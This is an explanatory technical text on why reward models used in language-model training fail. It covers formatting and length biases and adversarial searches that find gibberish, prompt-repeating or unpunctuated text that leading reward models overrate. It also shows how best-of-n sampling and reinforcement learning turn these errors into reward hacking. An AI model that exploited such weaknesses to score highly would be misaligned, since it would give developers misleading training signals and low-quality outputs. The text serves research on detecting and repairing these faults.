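Zhang, Xiong and colleagues checked how often formatting goes with preferred responses in existing data. Human users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chat models, slightly favoured bold text, which appeared in 7.6% of the responses they chose and 4.5% of those they rejected. In a set of comparisons that GPT-4 judged, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, while people showed little or no preference for them.

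The researchers then tested existing models on pairs of responses that differed only in format. FsfairX-Llama-3-8B, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, scored the version with bold text higher 95.5% of the time, but the version with emojis higher only 15% of the time. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately and combines the scores, was close to even on lists (50.5%) but scored the version with bold text higher 98% of the time.

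Formatting is harder than length to separate from quality, because every response has a length but fewer than 2.5% of the responses in the largest dataset contained bold text. Many training batches had none, which made the correlation in ODIN's loss unstable. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues used a similar loss, but they grouped the pairs that contained formatting and skipped the correlation term for batches without any.

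When two test responses differed only in formatting, an ordinary reward model trained on UltraFeedback pairs with the formatting left in chose the one with bold text 89.0% of the time and the one with a list 92.5% of the time. After the repair for both formats at once, these rates fell to 50.5% and 53.0%. The researchers also measured accuracy on the "chat hard" part of RewardBench, excluding pairs where only one response used the formatting. It changed little, from 71.4% before the repair to 72.8% after.

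The simpler alternative of deleting every pair that contained bold text or a list also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the training pairs, and accuracy on chat hard fell to 64.4%. Without the grouping step, using the correlation term to correct for bold text also reduced accuracy, from 98.3% to 84.2% on ordinary chat. Reducing a reward model's formatting bias can therefore make it worse at judging which response is better, so developers need to check both bias and accuracy.

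### Using answers to other prompts

A developer can't list every spurious feature in advance. In *RRM* (robust reward model), Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried to correct at once for all spurious features that don't depend on the prompt.

They start from a simple model of how people choose. Let $S$ be how much better one response serves the prompt than the other, and let $A$ be the difference in some artifact such as length, bold text or an opening phrase. The probability of preferring the first response depends on

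$$\beta_s S + \beta_a A$$

A good reward model should have $\beta_a = 0$. But suppose that the artifact is always proportional to quality in the training data, so that $A = kS$. The expression becomes $(\beta_s + k\beta_a)S$, and the data determine only the sum in brackets. A reward model that relies entirely on quality and one that relies entirely on the artifact fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind wouldn't separate them.

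To separate them, Liu and colleagues combined each prompt with responses to other prompts and added labels by rule:

- A response to the right prompt beats a response to any other prompt, even if people had rejected the former and preferred the latter.
- Two responses to other prompts tie, whatever their quality or formatting.

The rules can produce 14 extra examples from each original pair. Most are too easy to be useful, so the researchers scored a random half with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The training set grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million examples. The model they trained, based on Gemma-2-9b-it, takes both responses together and predicts which is better, unlike a reward model that scores each response on its own.

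The average score on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from the chat hard category (51.5% to 65.6%), and safety improved by less. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts affect mathematics and code less, so the repair helps less there. When they used each model to pick the best of 64 responses, the average length of the chosen response fell from 2,992 to 1,770 characters, and the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%.

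Planting an artifact in the training data gives more direct evidence about the cause. Liu and colleagues added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses and retrained both the ordinary and the robust model. They then added the same opening to a random 5% to 50% of new responses and had each model choose the best of 8 or 64. A model that ignored the opening would pick responses with it about as often as they occur. The ordinary model picked them more often than the robust one did when the opening was equally common. The opening introduces an answer without adding anything to it, so it also resembles the off-task responses that some judge models accept.

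Even with this method, a model could learn to ignore length when comparing irrelevant responses and still use it when both are relevant, because the longer response wins about 60% of the original pairs. Liu and colleagues argue that the added examples remove the influence of artifacts altogether, but their proof concerns the labels they set by rule, and a trained network might not treat all pairs alike. Leaving out the ties made little difference. It lowered a trained policy's length-adjusted win rate from 52.5% to 51.7% and slightly raised its overall score on another benchmark.

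The irrelevant responses in this method are all complete answers to other prompts. They can teach a reward model to check relevance, but they include no loops, fragments or unfinished answers, so the model learns little about those. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a more targeted approach, Crome, which explicitly separates the attributes that determine an answer's quality from those that only accompany it, and uses this division to generate synthetic answers. This gives developers more control over what the reward model learns from the pairs, provided they draw the division correctly.

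### Kinds of text missing from the training data

The Sudoku experiment on coverage gaps trained a classifier on 200,000 valid and 200,000 invalid grids, all ending in 1, so the classifier never learned how to treat grids ending in any other digit. It accepted 0.1% of invalid grids ending in 1 and 65.9% of those ending in 2 to 9.

The classifier still rejected 341 of those unfamiliar grids, but that helps little in reinforcement learning, because the policy moves toward whichever ones get high rewards. The translation metric BLEURT had a similar gap for long, repetitive text.

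In Sudoku, the researchers knew where the gap was because they had made it. Bukharin and colleagues developed a way to find gaps in large reward models whose weaknesses nobody had listed. They train a second language model to write responses that the target reward model likes and another reward model dislikes. If $r_1$ is the target's reward, $r_2$ is the other model's and $T(x)$ is the average $r_1$ for ordinary responses to the prompt, the attacker receives

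$$r_{\text{adv}}(x, y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x, y) - \lambda\, r_2(x, y) & \text{if } r_1(x, y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x, y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The constant $C$ makes failing the threshold worse than passing it. The researchers tried $\lambda$ values of 8, 10 and 12, so the attacker gains most from text that the second model scores very low. Suppose 0 is an average score from either model and $\lambda = 10$. A good response that both models score 1 earns $1 - 10 = -9$, while a response that the target scores 1 and the second model scores −2 earns $1 + 20 = 21$.

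The attacks targeted three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench at the time. An attack counted as successful if the target scored the attacker's response above an ordinary one but a reference judgement ranked the ordinary one higher. Four annotators compared about 50 pairs for each reward model without knowing which method had produced them, and two language models acted as additional judges.

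| Reward model | A kind of text it scored highly | Success by human judgement | By DeepSeek-R1 | By Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Responses that only repeat the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Long text with gibberish in the middle | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Text without punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Bukharin and colleagues describe these as success rates of over 80%, though the last one falls slightly short of that. The Skywork result is the most direct evidence that a leading reward model can give a high score to a restated question. The choice of judge matters a lot. For the second model, people rated most of the responses worse than the alternative, but Llama 405B rated only a minority of them worse.

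The rates measure how often a dedicated attacker succeeds. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary policy on each reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. By human judgement, its responses met the same criterion only 18% to 24% of the time, and many of them were good answers with small quirks such as too much formatting.

### Retraining on the text that an attack finds

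To close the gaps, Bukharin and colleagues paired each successful attack with an ordinary response that had scored above average, and labelled the ordinary response as preferred. They didn't need new human labels because the attack responses were nearly always bad. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

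The repair was tested on an 8-billion-parameter reward model, not on the three large ones. A policy trained with the repaired model stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained with an ordinary reward model. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the benchmark barely reflected the improvement. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, three times the 224 needed for ordinary training.

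If adding new training pairs fixes the scores, that doesn't prove a coverage gap was the cause, because new pairs would also correct a spurious feature. For example, good answers often reuse words from the prompt, and a reward model that had learned to reward this would give high scores to a response that only repeats the prompt. A developer would need to check the original training data to tell the two causes apart. If the data contains no responses that repeat the prompt, the fault is a gap. If it contains many good answers that reuse the prompt's words, a spurious feature is more likely.

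### Whether a repair covers other kinds of text

A repair is more valuable if it also works on bad text that nobody added to the training data. The longer training runs are some evidence that the retrained reward models generalize in this way. An ordinary policy writes different text from an attacker, so training would presumably have gone wrong sooner if the repair had covered only the exact patterns in the added pairs. Retrained judge models also rejected empty openings they had never seen in training, which suggests that the repair generalizes at least to phrases that resemble the added ones.

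Other results suggest that the protection is narrow. After Bukharin and colleagues retrained a reward model once, their next attack still found weaknesses in it. The attack failed after the second round, but this shows only that this search no longer worked with these two reward models. The method can't find text that both reward models overrate, and a different second model might expose other faults. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs also made the trained policies worse. The researchers think this is because the attacks resemble each other and the reward model overfits to them.

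The attacks also transferred poorly between reward models. Some attacks found on other models worked weakly on the Skywork model, but attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other. So the bad responses one developer collects may be of little use to another, and each new reward model may need its own search for attacks.

A repair can even make an untreated bias worse. The developers of OffsetBias took FsfairX-Llama-3-8B and trained it further on data meant to remove several known biases, though not those in formatting. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested both versions:

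| Feature added to an otherwise identical response | Chosen by FsfairX | Chosen by OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| List | 68.5% | 84.0% |
| Emoji | 15.0% | 28.0% |
| Exclamation mark | 28.5% | 38.0% |
| Link | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| Affirmative tone | 59.5% | 30.5% |

Four of the six figures moved toward 50%, so the extra training seems to have helped somewhat with features it didn't target. But the bias toward lists grew, and a mild bias toward an affirmative tone became a stronger bias against it. A developer who had tested only for the biases targeted by the new training data would have missed both changes.

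Pang and colleagues also mention continuing to collect human judgements on the policy's current outputs. This focuses the fixes on text that training produces, but it requires repeated labelling.

### What a reward model inherits from pretraining

A reward model starts with the weights of a pretrained language model, and it keeps some of that model's biases even after training on preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared how reward models built on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma, rank words associated with different values. Those built on Llama tended to favor words for agency, such as achievement and independence, while those built on Gemma tended to favor words for communion, meaning connection with other people.

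The researchers then looked for the same difference in the language models the reward models were built from. They compared the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma models assign to the words, and also used the difference between the two models as a reward. The same leanings appeared with both methods, in the instruction-tuned models and in the original pretrained ones, so the difference existed before any reward model training.

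*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* doesn't show that reward models inherit a preference for loops or gibberish, which is very different from a preference for one set of value words over another. But it suggests that when the preference data doesn't cover a kind of text, the reward may depend largely on how the pretrained model already represents that text. This could explain why different reward models overrate different kinds of junk, although the three that Bukharin and colleagues attacked also differed in their training data.

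Researchers could cleanly test whether the weaknesses come from the pretrained model or the preference data by training reward models from several pretrained models on the same preference pairs and attacking each one. If the weaknesses varied with the pretrained model, switching to a different one might help, though it would probably replace some weaknesses with others. If they came from the preference data, developers would do better to work on improving the data.

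### Faults in the code

A programming mistake can cause bad results even when the reward model has learned the right preferences. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI describe a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so that training favoured the text people liked least. The bug also affected the KL penalty, and the output stayed fluent. Labellers were told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy soon produced only text of that kind.

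A reversed sign is easy to detect if someone checks for it. If the sign is wrong, a reward model that picks the preferred response 70% of the time will appear to pick it 30% of the time. Accuracy well below 50% is therefore a reason to inspect the code for a bug, but it doesn't prove there is one. The reward model trained on Stack Exchange upvotes also did worse than chance, because it underrated ChatGPT's answers.

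A reanalysis of the study *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* raised another plain fault, truncated inputs. Reward models can read only a limited number of tokens, and code that shortens a long input to fit may cut out the passage that a question is about. The reward model then can't check answers against the passage, so it can only reward them for sounding plausible. If the code cuts off the end of the response instead, a response that promises five ideas and stops may look the same to the reward model as one that goes on to give them.

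Retraining on more preference pairs would not fix either fault. Before looking for a cause in the data, developers can run a few pairs with an obvious winner, including some long ones, through the full training code and read the exact text the reward model receives.

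## What the size of a reward does and does not tell you

Training mainly controls the differences between a reward model's scores for responses to the same prompt, at least when those responses are of a familiar kind. Reading a single score as a grade can therefore be misleading, even when the training data is clean and the code is correct.

### The zero can differ from prompt to prompt

Take a trained reward model $r$ and add to every reward an amount $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the response:

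$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$$

For any preference pair, the added amount cancels:

$$r'(x, y_c) - r'(x, y_r) = r(x, y_c) + c(x) - r(x, y_r) - c(x) = r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)$$

The Bradley–Terry loss depends on the rewards only through this difference, so $r$ and $r'$ have exactly the same loss, whatever $c(x)$ is. Suppose a reward model gives 3 and 1 to two responses to prompt A, and −5 and −7 to two responses to prompt B. A model that gives −5 and −7 to the responses to A, and 3 and 1 to the responses to B, would fit the preference data equally well. A filter that kept only positive rewards would keep only the responses to A under the first model and only the responses to B under the second.

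The offset $c(x)$ that a trained network learns depends on its pretrained weights and the course of training. It may correlate with the prompt's topic or difficulty, but the loss doesn't require that. Adding pairs whose rejected responses are answers to other prompts doesn't constrain $c(x)$, because the reward model still scores both responses in a pair with the same prompt. To give rewards for different prompts a common zero point, labellers would have to judge whether one response answers its prompt better than another response answers a different prompt.

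The shift $c(x)$ does no harm when rewards are compared only between responses to the same prompt. Best-of-n picks the same response with or without it. In reinforcement learning, the shift adds the average of $c(x)$ to the objective, and the policy can't change that average, so the best policy stays the same.

A single reward may reveal little about a response's quality. Wang and colleagues' best reward model, which scored 94.1 on RewardBench, gave the responses in that benchmark rewards from −33.50 to 2.654. A response with a reward of −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. This could happen because the reward's zero point differs between prompts, or because some prompts have two poor responses, one of which must still be the better. The reward alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

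GPT-5's scores are ambiguous in the same way. The Llama reward model that Zhang and colleagues attacked scored two of GPT-5's answers, one on graduate student life and one on a girl and her dog, more than 11 points above GPT-5's average. GPT-5 may have answered those two prompts unusually well, or the reward model may have a higher baseline score for them.

### The unit differs between reward models

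Multiplying the rewards by a constant does change the loss, so the preference data has some control over the scale. If a share $q$ of labellers would choose the first response, the expected loss is lowest when the reward gap is

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The best gap is 1.39 for $q = 0.8$ and 4.60 for $q = 0.99$. If everyone chooses the same response, there is no best gap, because a wider one always lowers the loss. Most pairs appear in the training data with a single label, so a large network that ranks them all correctly could keep lowering its training loss by scaling up its rewards. How much it scales them up depends on when training stops and on settings such as the learning rate.

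Cleaning the labels should also spread the rewards further apart. Wang and colleagues dropped the 22% of their samples that lacked a clear overall preference. An example is a pair where two annotators slightly preferred one response and a third slightly preferred the other. From two-to-one odds, the model would have learned a reward gap of only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Annotators were closer to unanimous on the remaining pairs, so fitting those pairs requires wider gaps.

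The size of the reward gap also depends on the loss. Wang and colleagues also tested a loss that subtracts a margin $m$ from the gap before applying the logistic function, where $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". For an agreement rate $q$, the gap that minimizes this loss is $m + \log[q/(1-q)]$. With $m = 3$ and $q = 0.82$, the gap is about 4.5, for which the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula would give 99% agreement instead of 82%.

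A developer could greatly change the scale of the rewards without making the rankings better or worse. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) compared the ordinary loss with one that includes a temperature, a constant that rescales the gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. The two reward models scored 93.8 and 93.7 on RewardBench.

Reward scales differ even between the two closely related reward models that Zhang and colleagues attacked. On the same 100 prompts, GPT-5's answers outscored random tokens by an average of 20.9 points with the Llama model and 16.1 with the Qwen model. In the first version of the search, the gibberish it found outscored GPT-5's answers by 16.2 points with the Llama model and 8.7 with the Qwen model, although it outscored them almost equally often with both models.

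### Large gaps and small differences in quality

A reward model's output layer is linear, and no further function confines the reward to a fixed range. Normalisation inside the network usually limits the size of the hidden state, and therefore the reward, but that limit need not be near the rewards of good answers. In Lambert's account of the Bradley–Terry model, a response with reward $r$ has a positive strength $e^{r}$, and the ratio of two responses' strengths gives the odds that one is preferred to the other. Each extra point of reward therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.7, however high the reward already is.

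The loss also barely corrects a gap that is too wide. Its slope on a correctly ordered pair is $1 - \sigma(\text{gap})$, which is about one ten-millionth at a gap of 16 points. Only pairs with the opposite label would narrow the gap, and the training data may contain no such pairs for an unfamiliar kind of text.

Even when the gap between two rewards is accurate, it measures how consistently people choose one response over the other, not how much better that response is. Nearly everyone will choose an explanation of photosynthesis over a copy with one spelling mistake, so the correct gap is large even though the difference is small. If readers split evenly between two essays that take opposite approaches, the correct gap is zero, however much the choice matters to each reader.

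In the data from Wang and colleagues, annotators rated two responses for helpfulness and also compared them. When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. The instructions encouraged this by telling annotators to choose the shorter response if the two were otherwise tied. If everyone follows that rule, the preference is unanimous and the Bradley–Terry gap is large, even though the annotators considered the responses equally good apart from length.

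Annotators could record such a preference as only "slightly better", but the ordinary loss doesn't use the strength of a preference. Wang and colleagues multiplied each pair's loss by its preference strength, from 1 to 3, which raised the RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7. This makes the model learn more from strong preferences, but the gap between two responses' rewards still doesn't measure how strongly annotators preferred one over the other.

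### Odds of ten million to one

The gibberish from the first search averaged +33.64 and GPT-5's answers averaged +17.48, a difference of 16.16 points. Read literally, the Bradley–Terry formula turns this into odds of

$$e^{33.64 - 17.48} = e^{16.16} \approx 10{,}400{,}000$$

to one in favour of the gibberish. If ten million people compared the two, about one would choose GPT-5's answer.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) say in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that they trained the series using only the Bradley–Terry objective, so the formula does apply to this reward model. They also used the logistic function of the reward gap as a probability while collecting data. For each human-labelled pair that the current reward model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs for further labelling. For pairs it got right, they retrieved fewer as the predicted probability of the correct choice rose.

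But the difference between two averages is only an illustration, because the formula applies to two responses to one prompt. Rewards for different prompts can have different zeros, but both averages cover the same 100 prompts, so any $c(x)$ cancels. Ten million to one is the geometric mean of the odds across the comparisons, and a few huge gaps in reward can raise it greatly. The average predicted chance of choosing the gibberish is at most $0.976 + 0.024 \times 0.5 = 98.8\%$, because the gibberish failed to beat GPT-5's answer in 2.4% of cases, and in those its predicted chance is at most 50%.

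Individual prompts give very different odds:

| Prompt and reward model | Gibberish | GPT-5 | Gap | Literal odds for the gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate student, Llama | +36.50 | +28.75 | 7.75 | 2,300 to 1 |
| Girl and her dog, Llama | +43.75 | +30.63 | 13.12 | 500,000 to 1 |
| Girl and her dog, Qwen | +15.56 | +14.38 | 1.18 | 3.3 to 1 |

Even the last row predicts that about three in four people would choose a jumble of code and foreign words over a story.

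No preference data could support the larger figures. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained on 26 million pairs. Even if every pair had compared gibberish with a good answer, odds of ten million to one in favour of the gibberish would mean that people chose the good answer only two or three times. These odds come from how the network behaves on text far from its training data.

Recalibration would help with ordinary text. A developer can group held-out pairs by reward gap, count how often people chose the higher-scoring response in each group, and divide all rewards by whatever constant makes the predicted rates match the observed ones. But this doesn't change which response scores higher. Dividing these rewards by 4 would still leave odds of $e^{4.04}$, or about 57 to one, in favour of the gibberish.

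### Training on absolute ratings

Regression gives the reward a fixed zero point because annotators rate every response on the same scale. In the data from Wang and colleagues, 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means not helpful, whatever the prompt. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the rating, so predicting 10 for a response rated 4 adds 36 to the loss. The Bradley–Terry loss, in contrast, does not increase when both rewards in a pair are too high by the same amount.

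Wang and colleagues report that the regression model's scores are typically between 0 and 4. They recommend the model for filtering training data with a fixed threshold, and say that a Bradley–Terry model can filter only by comparing responses to the same prompt. The two methods rank responses about equally well on RewardBench, so a developer who needs a threshold loses little accuracy by choosing regression.

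Further Bradley–Terry training doesn't preserve the fixed scale. The reward model with the range from −33.50 to 2.654 started as a regression model. After Bradley–Terry training, its highest reward was well below 4 and its lowest was far below 0. Wang and colleagues also extrapolated the model's weights, moving them about 1.5 times as far from the regression model as training had. Some of the wider range may come from that step.

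Ratings are comparable across prompts only if annotators apply the same standard to every prompt. Liu, Zeng and colleagues used only comparisons because they considered it impractical to enforce a shared standard across human and AI annotators. Ratings are also coarse, so two responses can get the same rating even when one is consistently preferred.

Training a reward model by regression doesn't prevent it from scoring bad text highly either. The output layer is linear, and the squared error constrains it only on responses like those in the training data. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward is a regression model, and Bukharin and colleagues got it to score text without punctuation above ordinary answers that people preferred. Regression does give the score a meaning on responses like the training data, which is useful for setting thresholds.

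### Centring and bounding the reward

A developer can also try to fix the zero by adding a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\lambda\,\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) + r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)^2$$

This term is smallest when the two rewards in a pair average zero, so it removes most of the freedom in $c(x)$. But it puts zero halfway between the rewards of whichever two responses the dataset contains for a prompt. Two excellent responses get the same midpoint as two terrible ones, so a positive reward still doesn't mean that a response is good.

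Many training algorithms centre the rewards afterwards instead. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. This removes both the prompt's zero point and the reward model's unit. It also limits how far one response can stand out. Suppose three honest answers get 17, 18 and 19 and a string of gibberish gets 33. After standardisation, the gibberish gets 1.72. If its original reward were 330, it would still get only 1.73, the maximum possible in a group of four.

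However, the gibberish still has the highest value in the group. The three honest answers get −0.73, −0.57 and −0.42. If the gibberish scored 330, they would all be within 0.02 of each other, and the algorithm could barely distinguish the best from the worst. Standardising rewards did not stop Zhang and colleagues from finding gibberish in their search, which used GRPO with groups of eight.

Squeezing each reward into a fixed range works similarly. Suppose a developer replaces the reward with $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt. The reference answer gets 0.5, an honest answer scoring 3 points higher gets 0.95, and gibberish scoring 16 points higher gets nearly 1. The gibberish's lead over the honest answer shrinks from 13 points to 0.05. This reduces the incentive to produce gibberish, but best-of-n would still choose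 the same response, because any function that always increases with the reward preserves the order.

### Disagreement and distance as warning signs

If we can't tell from the reward alone when it is wrong, a second measurement might help, such as the disagreement between two reward models. Models that learned the same preferences may still score unfamiliar text differently.

Bukharin and colleagues tested this in an artificial setting, using a large reward model in place of human judgement. They labelled a preference dataset with it and trained two smaller reward models on that data with different random seeds. After scaling each model's rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, they compared the disagreement between the two smaller models with the large model's score, which they treated as the true quality.

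The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses from a policy trained to attack one of the reward models. In a straight-line fit, disagreement would account for about 0.3% of the variation in quality in the first case and 49% in the second.

The attack probably explains part of the second figure, because it was designed to find this kind of disagreement. When the first model's reward is high throughout, the disagreement is large wherever the second model's reward is low, so the correlation may mostly show that the second model still gave bad text low scores. That is useful, but it is a favourable case, because two models that both overrate a string may agree on it.

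Some developers subtract a penalty for disagreement from the reward during training. Bukharin and colleagues argue against this because the penalty would mostly add noise among ordinary responses. The correlations instead support treating extreme disagreement as a signal to inspect or discard a response. An easy way to test this on gibberish would be to use the Qwen model to score the strings found with the Llama model, and vice versa.

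Another approach uses hidden states to measure confidence in a reward. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) group labelled responses by qualities such as coherence and correctness, find the centre of each group's hidden states, and measure how far a new response's hidden state lies from each centre. They report that these distances reliably measure confidence and that using them improves the language models trained on the reward.

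There is a mathematical reason to expect this to catch extreme rewards. The reward is a linear function of the hidden state $h$, so if $m$ is the centre of a group and $r_m$ is the reward the model would give at that centre, then

$$|r - r_m| = |w^\top (h - m)| \le \|w\|\,\|h - m\|$$

If a response scores far above $r_m$, its hidden state must be at least $|r - r_m|/\|w\|$ away from $m$. But this doesn't guarantee that bad text with an unremarkable reward is far from $m$. For example, the Qwen model gave gibberish +15.56 on a prompt where GPT-5's response scored +14.38.

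An extreme reward is a warning sign in itself. People comparing two competent answers rarely prefer one at odds of thousands to one. If a response beats a strong reference answer by 16 points, an error in the reward model is a more likely explanation than an answer that good.

### Accuracy and spread

The size of the gaps does matter for one purpose, which is how quickly a policy learns. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, separate a reward model's accuracy from its reward variance, which measures how widely it spreads the rewards of responses that the policy is likely to write:

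$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x, y) - r(x, y')\big)^2\Big]$$

A reward model's accuracy and the variance of its rewards can change independently. A model that gives 1.001, 1.002 and 1.003 to a bad, a middling and a good response has perfect accuracy and almost no variance. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses in proportion to how far their rewards exceed the average, so these rewards would hardly change the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance, so if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes ten times longer.

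Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies their variance by 100 without changing how well the model separates responses, so the researchers put every reward model on a common scale before comparing them. They used the reward model ArmoRM as the true measure of quality and trained five other reward models on its preferences, varying the share of prompts for which the policy generated the training pairs. They also made a copy of ArmoRM with the same rankings but smaller gaps between rewards.

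| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Flattened ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

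Razin and colleagues then trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters on each of these rewards. Training on the flattened copy improved true quality much more slowly than training on the less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect models worked better than training on ArmoRM itself. After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy.

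The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because it comes from six reward models, one of which the researchers deliberately made perfectly accurate and slow. They also found that training for longer on an imperfect reward model made true quality level off sooner and sometimes fall. In a separate experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own reward but not the largest rise in quality, because it was inaccurate. The measure of true quality, ArmoRM, is itself a reward model with a strong bias toward bold text.

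The training algorithm also matters. The test of the flattened copy used an algorithm that subtracts an average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would undo a uniform squeeze, since rewards of 1.001, 1.002 and 1.003 become the same standardised values as 1, 2 and 3. Dividing would also magnify any noise in those small gaps.

The variance of rewards barely reflects rare errors. If a policy writes a string of gibberish once in a million responses and the string scores 16 points above the average, those responses add only $16^2/1{,}000{,}000 \approx 0.0003$ to the variance. A developer who checked the spread of rewards before training would see nothing unusual, even if training later made the string common.

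### Sound and unsound uses of the number

A reward model's score is most trustworthy for ranking responses to the same prompt when all of them resemble the model's training data. The scale's zero and unit do not affect the ranking. Liu, Zeng and colleagues describe the score as the quality of a response relative to alternatives for the same prompt. Even in these rankings, small gaps deserve little weight, because a gap of 0.1 corresponds to a predicted chance of only 52.5% that people will prefer the higher-scoring response.

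Average rewards can be compared if they are measured on the same prompts. Each prompt has its own zero point for reward, which cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. So if a policy's average reward on the same 100 prompts rises from 12 to 14, the reward model rates the new responses higher on average. If the prompts changed between measurements, they may account for the entire rise.

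A fixed quality threshold, such as keeping every response that scores above 10, isn't sound with a Bradley–Terry reward model. Pooling responses to many prompts and keeping the highest scorers isn't sound either, because it favours prompts whose scores have a higher baseline. A developer who wants a threshold can use a regression model, or require each response to beat a reference answer to the same prompt. Both options still depend on the reward model having been trained on similar text.

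Raw scores from different reward models aren't comparable. GPT-5's answers averaged +17.48 with one model and +8.12 with the other, but that doesn't mean the first model rated them higher relative to other responses. Rescaling both models on a shared set of ordinary responses makes typical scores comparable, but scores far outside that set's range may still not be. It is safer to compare the share of responses that beat a reference answer, because that share depends only on how each model orders the responses.

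## How selection and training turn rare scoring errors into common outputs

Scoring a bad response too highly does little damage while the language model almost never writes that response. But best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both make high-scoring responses more common, and a few short formulas show by how much.

### Best-of-n sampling

Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad, and the reward model scores it above every good one. Best-of-n returns a bad response whenever the $n$ samples contain at least one, which happens with probability

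$$1 - 0.999^n$$

This is 1.6% at $n = 16$ and 63% at $n = 1{,}000$.

Best-of-$n$ can multiply a response's probability by at most $n$, because the language model has to generate a response before it can be selected. This limit rules out most gibberish. For example, a string of 200 tokens, each with probability 1 in 100,000 under the model, has a probability of about $10^{-1000}$, so no practical number of samples will include it.

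The share of selected responses that are bad keeps growing with $n$ only if nothing outscores the bad response. If 1% of good responses score higher, that share is 1.4% at $n = 16$ and 3.5% at $n = 100$, but only 0.003% at $n = 1{,}000$, because 1,000 samples nearly always include one of those good responses.

The same reasoning shows how far best-of-n moves from the starting policy. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's responses that a given response outscores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the density of $u$ for the winning response as $nu^{n-1}$, compared with 1 for an ordinary sample. The KL divergence is therefore

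$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

or 1.84 at $n = 16$ and 5.91 at $n = 1{,}000$. (If some responses tie, this is an upper bound, which is how *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) states it.)

Researchers can estimate the results for many values of $n$ from one pool of samples. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), they draw 256 responses per prompt and sort them from lowest to highest reward. If $n$ of the 256 are then drawn at random, the response at rank $i$ wins with probability

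$$P_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{256}{n}$$

When best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ different responses at random from a pool of 256, it selects the pool's highest-scoring response with probability $n/256$. If that response is bad, it would be selected 6.25% of the time at $n = 16$. However, a response with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is missing from about 77% of such pools, so researchers need many prompts to detect an error this rare.

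### Training with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has no cap like the factor of $n$. For one prompt, the objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$. It can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

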